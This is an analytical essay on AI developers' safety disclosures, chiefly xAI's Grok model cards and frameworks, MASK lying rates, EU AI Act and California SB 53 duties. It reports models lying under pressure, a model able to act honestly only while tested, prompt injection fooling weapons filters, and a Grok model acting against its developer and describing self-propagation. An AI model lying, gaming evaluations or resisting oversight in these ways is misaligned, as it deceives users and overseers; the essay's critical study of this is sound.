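MASK tests whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 situations in which a model has a reason to lie, and published 1,000 of them. In one, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The researchers also asked the same question several times in neutral terms to find out how the model answers without pressure. If these answers are consistent and the model's answer under pressure contradicts them, it has lied.

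This separates lying from ignorance, which many tests of truthfulness don't do. A model that sincerely gets a fact wrong is inaccurate but honest. Another language model interprets the answers, so the method can make mistakes. When the researchers checked 150 cases by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

Evasive answers, refusals and cases in which the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies, so a 43% dishonesty rate doesn't mean the model was honest 57% of the time. According to Stein-Perlman, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%. In principle, a model could stay within xAI's limit while lying 49% of the time and evading every other question.

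The limit was also easy to meet. Eight of ten well-known models in the MASK paper were already below 50%, including GPT-4o at 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 26.6%. The other two, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's own Grok 2, would have failed. Grok 4 was clearly better than Grok 2 but roughly level with GPT-4o, a model more than a year older.

Part of that improvement came from an instruction in the system prompt telling the model to be honest. xAI wrote that it sharply reduced deception, but didn't give the rate without it. When Ren and colleagues tried a similar instruction on two older and much smaller models, it raised honesty by about 9 and 12 percentage points. If the effect on Grok 4 was that large, the model would have lied slightly more than half the time without the instruction, which would have put it over the limit. That is only a guess, since Grok 4 may respond to instructions quite differently.

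### Stein-Perlman's objections

Stein-Perlman thinks the MASK limit would be inadequate even with a better number. In the zoo example, the model lies because somebody gave it a job in which lying would help, whereas loss of control involves a model that pursues its own aims against its developer's wishes. If such a model were clever enough to be dangerous, it could behave honestly during tests so that the company would deploy it, and a benchmark couldn't distinguish it from a model that is always honest.

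This objection seems logically right to me, and xAI concedes most of it. xAI warns in its framework that a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, intentionally or not, but then uses such a test as its only criterion. Stein-Perlman would rather companies restricted what a model could do if it turned out to be untrustworthy, or investigated its behaviour in depth, as he says Google DeepMind and Anthropic plan to.

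He also disputes xAI's claim that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. On the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. A week later, Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. The published conversations are weak evidence, because a company can have a flaw in its chat-sharing feature and still guard its model weights well. The alleged theft is more relevant, since a determined group could bribe or threaten an employee. xAI offered no audit or test results to support its claim. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters on which xAI's biology argument depends.

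His main complaint about misuse is that xAI relied on safeguards without reporting any attempt to break them. He doubted the safeguards because he found that, even after the card came out, Grok 4 still answered a direct question about making a nerve agent.

### The case for the framework

Grok 4 probably posed little risk of catastrophe, and even xAI's critics thought so. Mowshowitz called the card "profoundly unserious" but presumed that the model posed no substantial catastrophic risk at the time. Stein-Perlman thinks misuse through a company's own servers is a relatively small problem, and that the risk from models with aims of their own was very small in 2025 because they weren't capable enough. On that view, a crude limit on loss of control did little harm in August 2025, and would be dangerous only if xAI still relied on it once its models were much more capable.

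xAI was also right to work out where an attacker needs help and block those steps. A model that refuses everything about viruses is useless to the people who make vaccines, and one that refuses only declared terrorists is useless as a safeguard. A list of specific steps, drawn up with specialists and enforced by filters, is a sensible way between the two. Including harmless questions in the SecureBio set was a good decision for the same reason, because a company that measures only dangerous answers can get a perfect score by blocking the whole subject.

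xAI's strongest claim to credit is that it published numbers. Amazon's framework describes its thresholds in words, so outsiders can argue about whether a model has reached one but can't prove it. Anyone with access to Grok can run the public part of MASK and compare the result with xAI's limit. The limit proved its worth almost at once, when xAI's next card showed a new coding model over it.

Outsiders can repeat MASK and check xAI's limit on it, but the test has little to do with losing control of a model. The answer rate on restricted questions is more relevant because it has a great deal to do with biological weapons. xAI keeps those questions private, for good reason, but it also left the result out of the card. If xAI had added the result to the table and named SecureBio beside it, readers could have seen whether Grok 4 met the limit, and an attacker would have learned nothing useful.

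## August 2025 to late 2026: disclosure becomes a legal duty

xAI published its report on Grok 4 eighteen days after a new part of the EU's AI Act took effect. Since 2 August 2025, a company that launches one of the most capable models in Europe has had to assess whether it could contribute to large-scale harm, and answer to the European Commission for the result. California added a duty to inform the public in January 2026. The European rules cover far more detail than the Californian ones, but almost all of that detail goes to a regulator, which treats it as confidential.

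### The European duties

The Act's strictest rules apply to systemic-risk models, which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's guidance, the developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Amazon released Nova Premier in April 2025 and xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, so both companies got two more years to comply for those models. Few people may still be using them by then.

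The Act states these duties in general terms. The details are in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow the Code can more easily prove that they obey the law. Only one of the Code's three chapters deals with dangerous capabilities, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full.

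A signatory must first write a safety framework and approve it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must divide each main risk into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the developer must estimate when a future model will reach it.

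xAI's August 2025 framework doesn't fit this description well. Its two limits concern how many restricted questions a model answers and how often it lies, so they measure safeguards and behaviour, not ability. Amazon does define its three thresholds by ability, but it attached no measurement to them.

The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, large-scale hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. xAI did not test Grok 4 for radiological or nuclear risks, and Amazon's framework has no threshold for manipulation. Under the Code, either gap would be harder to justify for a new model.

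### What the AI Office receives

The main document is the Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take another 15 business days if it sends an interim version that explains why it considers the risk acceptable.

This report would have to include much of what Amazon and xAI left out of their public ones. The developer must give all test results that bear on the risk, how it scored them, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and human results on the same tests where available. It must compare the risk with safeguards on against the model's full abilities. It must also attach at least five randomly chosen questions and answers from each test, so that officials can judge whether a failure was a refusal or a mistake. Such samples would have helped with Nova Premier's hacking tests, where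 Amazon itself wasn't sure which it was seeing.

The report must also contain a detailed argument for going ahead, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. Amazon has never published anything like those conditions. A developer must generally send an update every six months for its most capable models. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

Outsiders must do some of the testing, and they must not depend on the developer financially or answer to its managers. A company can skip outside testing if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. Under the Code, 20 business days counts as enough time for most evaluations, which would be generous for teams used to testing against a launch date.

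After release, the developer must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. xAI deleted a paragraph about the UK AI Security Institute from its Grok 4 card, but an evaluator working under these terms could publish the results itself. This access requirement is probably the part of the chapter most likely to produce public evidence, although the developer chooses the evaluators using criteria that it writes and publishes.

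Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities, with deadlines that depend on the type of incident. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach (including theft of the model), ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

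### What the public receives

Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The developer makes that judgement first. If it decides to publish, it can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must still describe the test results and safeguards at a "high level". The chapter sets no date for the summary and doesn't require it to include any scores.

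A company could apparently meet this duty by announcing on a page that it tested its model for four risks and found all four acceptable. Such a page might fail all five questions for judging a report, even if the AI Office had good answers to them on file.

A developer can show a regulator material it could never publish, such as a model's answers about growing a pathogen, and the regulator can compare results across companies. But a hospital or ministry choosing between models can't see this information. Confidential reporting also works only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to check what it receives. The chapter's chairs wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose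 models by 2030.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that even the regulator will see the most important judgements in testing: what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop looking. She argues that nobody compels developers to disclose these as decisions. That seems too harsh on the Model Report, in which a company must justify the release and explain how it decided on it. Her objection is stronger on when to stop looking, because a developer can describe every test it ran in detail without explaining why it didn't run another.

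### Who signed what

Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code and are among 21 companies on the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI is listed separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta isn't listed.

xAI announced its choice on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright rules an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

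The two chapters that xAI rejected, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), have little to do with weapons. Under the Transparency chapter, a developer fills in a standard form on the model's design, training data, computing power, energy use and intended uses, keeps it for ten years, and gives the AI Office a copy on request. Businesses that build on the model can ask for the information they need and should normally get it within 14 days. The chapter encourages publication but doesn't require it. Under the Copyright chapter, a developer must respect websites' instructions to crawlers, avoid sites that authorities have identified as persistent infringers, take steps to prevent infringing output, and handle complaints from rights holders.

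xAI therefore accepted the chapter that matters most for dangerous capability reports. It also remains subject to the law behind the other two and has to show by other means that it complies. The loss is greatest for businesses building on Grok, because they can't hold xAI to the form or the 14 days. Even a completed form wouldn't have told them how Grok did on a virology test, though the figure for computing power would help to settle whether a model is above the 10^25 line.

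### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could ask questions but couldn't compel answers. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming, while larger ones had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The AI Office gained its formal powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, including Amazon. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent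 company would exceed €9 billion.

In the European Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough. It adds that in one important way "nothing changes in August". Starting with dialogue is a sensible way to get cooperation from companies that know far more about their models than the regulator does. But a developer with serious gaps in its testing might correct them, or promise to, without anyone outside the talks hearing about it.

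The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said those questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

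Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said that not every developer had received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Mistral didn't immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. A company that received no request in August could have already satisfied the AI Office, still been in talks with it, or had no systemic-risk model.

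The actions made public since then concern other developers. In October the AI Office was reported to be investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments, according to news reports summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any such action against xAI, Mistral or Amazon. Its investigation of sexualised images made with Grok, opened in January 2026, falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*).

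xAI and Mistral did come up once before. In October 2025 a Dutch privacy authority's inquiry into chatbots' election advice appeared to expose early violations of the Act by OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, and the Commission received the findings, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows*. The Commission had no power to act on them at the time, and the inquiry wasn't about weapons.

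The regulator has good reason to start with real break-ins, but incidents are a poor guide to which developers have tested too little, since a company that doesn't look for dangerous behaviour will find less of it. Organisations that signed an open letter described by Uuk raised the related problem that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computing power they used. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

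### California's requirement to publish

California's governor signed *SB 53* on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect in January 2026 and, unlike the European Code, gives the public a definite right to some risk information by the day a model is released.

The law applies to frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the European figure. Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report when it releases one, with facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. The important duties fall on large developers, meaning those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must also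 publish summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- anything else they did to follow their safety framework

Developers can include all of this in a system card. They must publish the information by the time they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. xAI took six weeks to publish its Grok 4 card, and Amazon took eight weeks to publish one for Nova 2 Lite. Either delay would now be illegal for a model covered by this law.

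Large developers must also publish their safety framework, review it every year and comply with it. A company's voluntary promise can therefore become enforceable. If the company redacts part of a document, it generally has to describe and justify the redaction. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban might discourage claims as broad as Amazon's about its outside reviewers' conclusions on Nova Premier. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties.

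A summary can still be very thin, because the law requires developers to report results but does not require scores, methods or sample answers. The summary also covers only the assessments the developer carried out under its own framework, so a company that promises few tests has few results to report.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a gap. It covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a cyberattack on that scale, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so helping a human hacker apparently doesn't count. Most of developers' published hacking thresholds and tests concern that kind of help, so a developer could perhaps leave the results out.

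The table compares the two sets of rules for a large developer with a model that both cover.

| | EU Code: to the AI Office | EU Code: to the public | SB 53: to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text | Summary, if necessary | Full text, with redactions explained |
| Test results | All relevant results and methods | High-level description, if necessary | Summary |
| Sample answers | At least five per test | None | None |
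| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, or the reason for having none | No specific duty | Extent of their involvement |
| Deadline for model's report | Release, or 15 business days later with an interim version | None | Release |
| Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days | None | None (the state gets a report within 15 days) |

### Which models these laws cover

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above either threshold, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train it. A common rule of thumb for estimating this is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of text), then by six. If all 598 billion parameters of Amazon's Ergo were active for every token, the model would have passed the European threshold after about 2.8 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 28 trillion.

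Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time, and only those active parameters count towards training compute. If Ergo used a twentieth of its parameters, it would have to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to pass the European threshold and 560 trillion to pass the Californian one. The model could plausibly be covered by both laws, by the European one alone, or by neither. If it was above the Californian threshold, SB 53 required Amazon to publish a summary of its risk assessment on 1 December, the day it released the model, but otherwise the law required nothing.

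Amazon's revenue is far above California's $500 million threshold, and xAI's total includes the revenue of its owner, SpaceX. Mistral is the most likely of the three to be exempt from the state's stricter duties because of its size. The European rules have no revenue threshold, and they also apply to open-weight models that pose systemic risk.

The Code's chairs wrote the safety chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise that threshold or give developers a quick way to contest it.

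### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote that November.) On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose promise covers xAI. Amazon and Mistral are not on the list.

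An auditor could be valuable at xAI, which has published safety limits without showing that Grok 4 met the one on biological weapons. An auditor's conclusions help outsiders only if somebody publishes them, however. Oddly, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the people who will presumably check those controls.

### Did the laws change what developers published?

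If the laws had an effect, developers should have disclosed earlier, more fully or more often around the time the duties began. The timing of xAI's disclosures fits this pattern, but Amazon's does not.

| Date | Duty or outside pressure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Seoul deadline for safety frameworks | Amazon's framework and xAI's draft |
| 7 July 2025 | | Amazon's Nova Premier report |
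| 14–17 July 2025 | xAI's Pentagon contract; criticism of the Grok 4 release | |
| 2 August 2025 | European duties begin | |
| 20 August 2025 | | xAI's framework and Grok 4 card |
| 30 December 2025 | | xAI's new framework |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| 27 January 2026 | | Amazon's Nova 2 Lite report |
| 2 August 2026 | European enforcement begins | |

Amazon published its framework and its first dangerous capability report before either law applied. The framework came out in February, in time for the deadline in the Seoul promise, which suggests that the promise mattered. Amazon's first and second reports each came about two months after the model they covered. Amazon may have had the coming laws in mind throughout, but the timing can be explained without them.

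xAI's August documents have several possible causes. The company had just agreed to sign a chapter that calls for a safety framework, and it published one three weeks later. It had also missed its own deadline for that framework by three months, so the European date may have been what finally got it finished. The Grok 4 card is harder to credit to Europe. The Act gave xAI until 2027 to comply for that model, and even the Code wouldn't necessarily have required a public card. Researchers at rival companies had been attacking xAI in public since mid-July over exactly this document, and their criticism seems the more likely cause.

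Government contracts probably did less to prompt disclosure. The Defense Department announced its award before xAI published the model card, so a public report can't have been a condition of getting it. xAI may still have published the card to reassure its new customer.

The best evidence that SB 53 had an effect comes from December 2025, when xAI replaced its framework two days before the law took effect. It changed the title from *Risk Management Framework* to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, close to the law's term, "frontier AI framework". This seems unlikely to be a coincidence. But xAI kept both of its numerical limits unchanged, which was allowed because SB 53 requires developers to have thresholds but doesn't specify how strict they must be.

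Companies were revising their frameworks throughout 2025, so the timing of an update is limited evidence of why it was made. *Indicator Risk Governance* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which compares frameworks with the Code, uses versions from April 2025 for OpenAI, May for Anthropic, July for Meta and September for Google DeepMind. Meta updated its framework less than three weeks before the European duties began, although it never signed the Code.

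Mistral is the strongest example of the European rules failing to produce public evidence. It signed all three chapters of the Code, but four months after the duties began, METR found no published safety framework from it. Mistral may have sent one to the AI Office, or it may have released no new systemic-risk model in that time. Either would be consistent with the Code, but outsiders can't tell them apart from a failure to comply. The AI Office could resolve much of this uncertainty by listing the models for which it has received a Model Report, without revealing anything about how to misuse them.

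Public pressure has also had mixed results. In September 2026, New York's city council called AI companies to a hearing on safety. *These firms owe it to the public* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to testify under oath, but the council had to subpoena xAI.

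## September 2025 to late 2026: xAI's later model cards

xAI had taken six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4. Its later cards came out much closer to release, and the newest ones cover more dangers. But xAI has never published a firm score on a test of dangerous ability that would make it hold a model back. In 2025 it argued that its models were capable but well guarded. By July 2026 it was calling them "sub-threshold" without publishing the threshold.

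### Releases and main results

The scores in this table come from xAI's own model cards. Where xAI tested a model both with and without step-by-step reasoning, the table shows the scores with reasoning. The first row shows the API version of Grok 4 for comparison.

| Model | Released | Date on card | VCT | Dishonesty on MASK | AgentHarm compliance | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 60% | 43% | 14% | CyBench, 43% |
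| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 28.7% | 71.9% | 17% | CyBench, 22.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 54.5% | 47% | 8% | CyBench, 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | by 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 61% | 49% | 14% | CyBench, 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | by 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 54% | 27% (modified test) | 30% | CyBench, 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 30 April 2026 | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
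| Grok 4.5 | 8–9 July 2026 | 14 July 2026, revised 20 July | 65.5% | 0.67% (MASK-Rectified) | not reported | CyberGym, 80.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | 67.4% | 1.90% (MASK-Rectified) | not reported | CyberGym, 79.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | by late 2026 | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |

Most of these cards seem to have been on time. The Grok Code Fast 1 card is dated 26 August 2025, two days before xAI announced the model in a post that TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1* quotes. The date on the Grok 4.6 card matches the release date reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The Grok 4.20 card may have been late, because the model was already public when xAI wrote the card.

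Grok 4.5 is the most likely case of a late card. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, and the earliest known card bears the date 14 July. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, wrote that the model became public on 9 July with no card. That would make the card five or six days late, which would break California's SB 53 if the model is large enough for the law to cover. The evidence is thin, though. Park's outlet, Forkast, appears to use AI programs as reporters. It made the same complaint about the next model in Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026), although that model's card carries the launch date. (A date on a card doesn't prove that xAI posted it that day, so Forkast could be right both times.)

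The public record is incomplete for two models. Vals AI's *Grok 4.3* gives that model's release date as 30 April 2026, and Microsoft, which sells access to it, refers customers to an xAI card. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists Grok 4.7 as available and describes it as built for coding and knowledge work, but it is unclear whether xAI has published a card for it.

### Over the limit on lying

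Six days after xAI set its 50% limit for dishonesty on MASK, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI acknowledged that this was higher than Grok 4's rate but didn't mention the limit.

xAI gave two reasons for considering the release safe. It expected people to use the model for programming and not widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". The model was also weaker than Grok 4 on every test of dangerous ability. As for why the model lied so often, xAI suspected its own safety training, which had taught the model to answer anything that didn't show clear criminal intent.

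The argument from weak ability is fairly good, because a model that solves nine of 40 CyBench challenges is unlikely to escape anyone's control, however much it lies. The argument from intended use is much worse. A coding agent edits files and runs commands, so it can do more damage than a chatbot, and a programmer may not notice if it lies about its work. In AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions to take over an agent, attacks on this model succeeded 26.9% of the time. xAI offered the model free through GitHub Copilot, Cursor and five other coding tools.

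The limit also had no exception for coding models, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. He wondered what account of losing control would exclude agents that write code. xAI had just chosen MASK as its only numerical test for loss of control, so if it had argued that MASK was the wrong test for coding models, it would have had no numerical test for them.

The next release also exceeded the limit in one of its two modes. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. xAI found that a few sentences in the system prompt telling the model to answer truthfully and not mislead the user cut the rates to 21% and 54%, which still left the model over the limit without reasoning. xAI nevertheless left these sentences out of the system prompt it deployed and advised developers who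 particularly needed truthful answers to add them.

This experiment also strengthens the suspicion that Grok 4 passed only because of its own honesty instruction. If that instruction had a 26-point effect, as on Grok 4 Fast with reasoning, Grok 4's rate without it would be about 69%.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model narrowly met the 50% limit on lying, with rates of 49% with reasoning and 46% without. xAI used 1,000 questions, so the higher rate is ten lies below the limit, and with sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 52%. xAI writes that training the model to be honest lowered its rate of lying. That may be true, but both rates are higher than Grok 4's.

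### An error in the refusal tests

In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI also admitted that for earlier cards it had mistakenly run only the English portion of its main refusal test. The full test consists of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. The near-zero answer rates for Grok 4 and the two models after it were therefore no evidence of how those models handled requests in Arabic or Russian.

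With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests with reasoning turned on and 5% with it off. xAI still concluded that the model "refuses almost all harmful requests". The rate with jailbreaks was lower, at most 2%, but xAI apparently counted only requests that the model had refused before the jailbreak, so the two rates aren't comparable.

xAI deserves credit for this admission, because the test is private and outsiders could not have found the error. It didn't publish corrected figures for the earlier models, however.

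The same card has the first results for xAI's filters on biological and chemical weapons. The filters missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When testers used prompt injection, adding text meant to fool the filters, they missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones.

These are the closest figures xAI has published to a result on its other limit, an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions. The filters alone were within that limit on direct questions, but on biology questions with prompt injection they missed four times as many as it would allow. The comparison is loose because xAI doesn't say whether these were the questions it wrote with SecureBio, and the model may refuse some requests that get past the filters. xAI could have resolved this by publishing the answer rate itself.

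By April 2026, in the Grok 4.20 card, xAI no longer gave miss rates for the filter, though it repeated word for word its claim that the filter stops almost all direct requests.

### Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains its most serious work on loss of control. Besides MASK, xAI ran an automated audit, in which one AI program builds detailed scenarios that put pressure on the model to misbehave. The rate at which the model acted against xAI's interests fell to 4%, from 12% for Grok 4. xAI also reported that when testers asked what the model would choose to do without any duties, it wrote of modifying itself, increasing its own intelligence and propagating itself. Such answers are weak evidence about how a model would behave, but a company concerned only with its image would have left them out.

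The model's misuse results were mostly worse than Grok 4's. It complied with 30% of AgentHarm's malicious tasks, about twice Grok 4's rate. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of the audit's cases, up from 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the model being better at following system prompts. That is a problem for any model sold through an API, because the customer can write much of the system prompt.

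xAI gave outside evaluators an early version to test for refusals, deception and scheming. It doesn't name them or report what they found.

In the biology chapter, xAI wrongly states that Grok 4.20 does worse than people on CloningScenarios, a set of multi-step problems about genetic cloning. Its own table shows that the model scored 67% and people scored 60%. The sentence is nearly identical to one in the Grok 4.1 card, where it was true because Grok 4.1 had scored 46%. xAI seems to have copied the conclusion without checking it against the new results.

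Grok 4's VCT score also changed, from 60% in the November card to 55% in the April one, and xAI doesn't explain why. xAI used only text questions in November and doesn't say whether it did so in April, so it may have added the harder questions with images. A five-point difference between models on different cards may reflect only a change in the test.

xAI had defended Grok 4 on the grounds that it was worse at hacking than a human professional. It instead argued that Grok 4.20, which solved 53% of the CyBench challenges, did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities" and so didn't substantially increase the risk. That baseline rises whenever a rival releases a stronger model, which can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep.

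The clearest published judgement of Grok 4.3 comes from Microsoft, which sells the model through its cloud service. *grok-4.3*, the page where customers choose the model, describes it as "less safe than other models evaluated", with higher risks of harmful content and successful jailbreaks. Microsoft requires customers to add safety instructions and a content filter, and warns that even these will probably not remove all the risks. The harms it lists are hateful, sexual and violent content and the glorification of self-harm, so this is evidence of weak safeguards in general, not of any ability to help with weapons.

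### A threshold without a number

SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026), the first card for Grok 4.5, describes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold". The model scored 65.5% on the VCT, about three times the average for expert virologists. The card for the next model, Grok 4.6, also titled *Model Card* (2026), reports a score of 67.4% and places the model "below the FAIF safety thresholds". According to the card, xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (FAIF) "defines the capability thresholds".

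The published frameworks don't support this. In the December 2025 version, xAI includes benchmark scores among the things it reviews before a release. As in August, though, the only limits that would require it to act are the two on restricted questions and on lying. xAI says it plans "to add additional thresholds tied to other benchmarks".

A new version took effect on 30 June 2026, just over a week before the release of Grok 4.5. In it, xAI refers to "risk tiers" and to analysing "whether a threshold has been reached", but the sections on assessing and accepting risk give no number for any tier and omit both of the old limits. The only figure xAI has ever published as a possible threshold for VCT is the 15% it gave as an example in its February 2025 draft. Grok 4.5 scored more than four times that, although xAI may have meant that figure for a model with its safeguards on.

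xAI used to describe lower scores in stronger terms. In August 2025 it wrote that Grok Code Fast 1, with 28.7%, "does exceed a human expert at troubleshooting wetlab virology experiments". In the cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, which scored 61% and 54%, it said it had introduced filters in response to the biology and chemistry results. Both of those cards printed the human scores beside the model's. The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 leave them out.

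A model can outscore virologists on a written test and still be below a sensible threshold, such as Amazon's, which depends on what a non-expert could do with the model's help. xAI may have an internal tier of the same kind. To place a model below it, the company would need evidence about what people can do with the model, but none of its cards reports an uplift study. The June framework lists "human uplift studies" only as one method its evaluations may include. Amazon commissioned a study of nearly 800 people for a model that scored less than half as well on VCT.

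xAI also chose an odd group of users for its conclusion. It says the results indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Trained biologists know much of the material already, so a model could add little to their abilities and a great deal to a novice's. The UK AI Security Institute's finding, which xAI deleted from the Grok 4 card, concerned non-experts, and nothing in the later cards suggests that Grok 4.5 or 4.6 would help them less.

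The June framework improves on its predecessor. It follows the EU's Code of Practice in covering four risks, including harmful manipulation, and it makes evaluation a condition of public release. xAI also commits to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. The section on release decisions no longer has an exception for models whose expected benefits outweigh the risks. But readers can no longer compare a model's published result with a published limit, as Stein-Perlman did under the old framework to find that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded it.

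### Two versions of the Grok 4.5 card

xAI revised the Grok 4.5 card six days after the date on the original. The revision, SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) of 20 July, has no list of changes, so a reader has to compare the two documents line by line to find them.

The most important change concerns the biology and chemistry tests. In the first version, xAI wrote that it had scored WMDP "under release-tracked safeguards", meaning those in the public product. In the second, xAI deleted that phrase and stated that all tests in the chapter ran without safeguards unless otherwise noted. Every score in the chapter stayed the same, to the tenth of a percentage point.

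xAI may simply have described the tests wrongly the first time. That seems the likeliest explanation, since Grok 4.20 had similar scores on WMDP with its safeguards off. It is also possible that xAI ran WMDP again and the safeguards made no difference, or that it changed the description without checking how it had run the tests.

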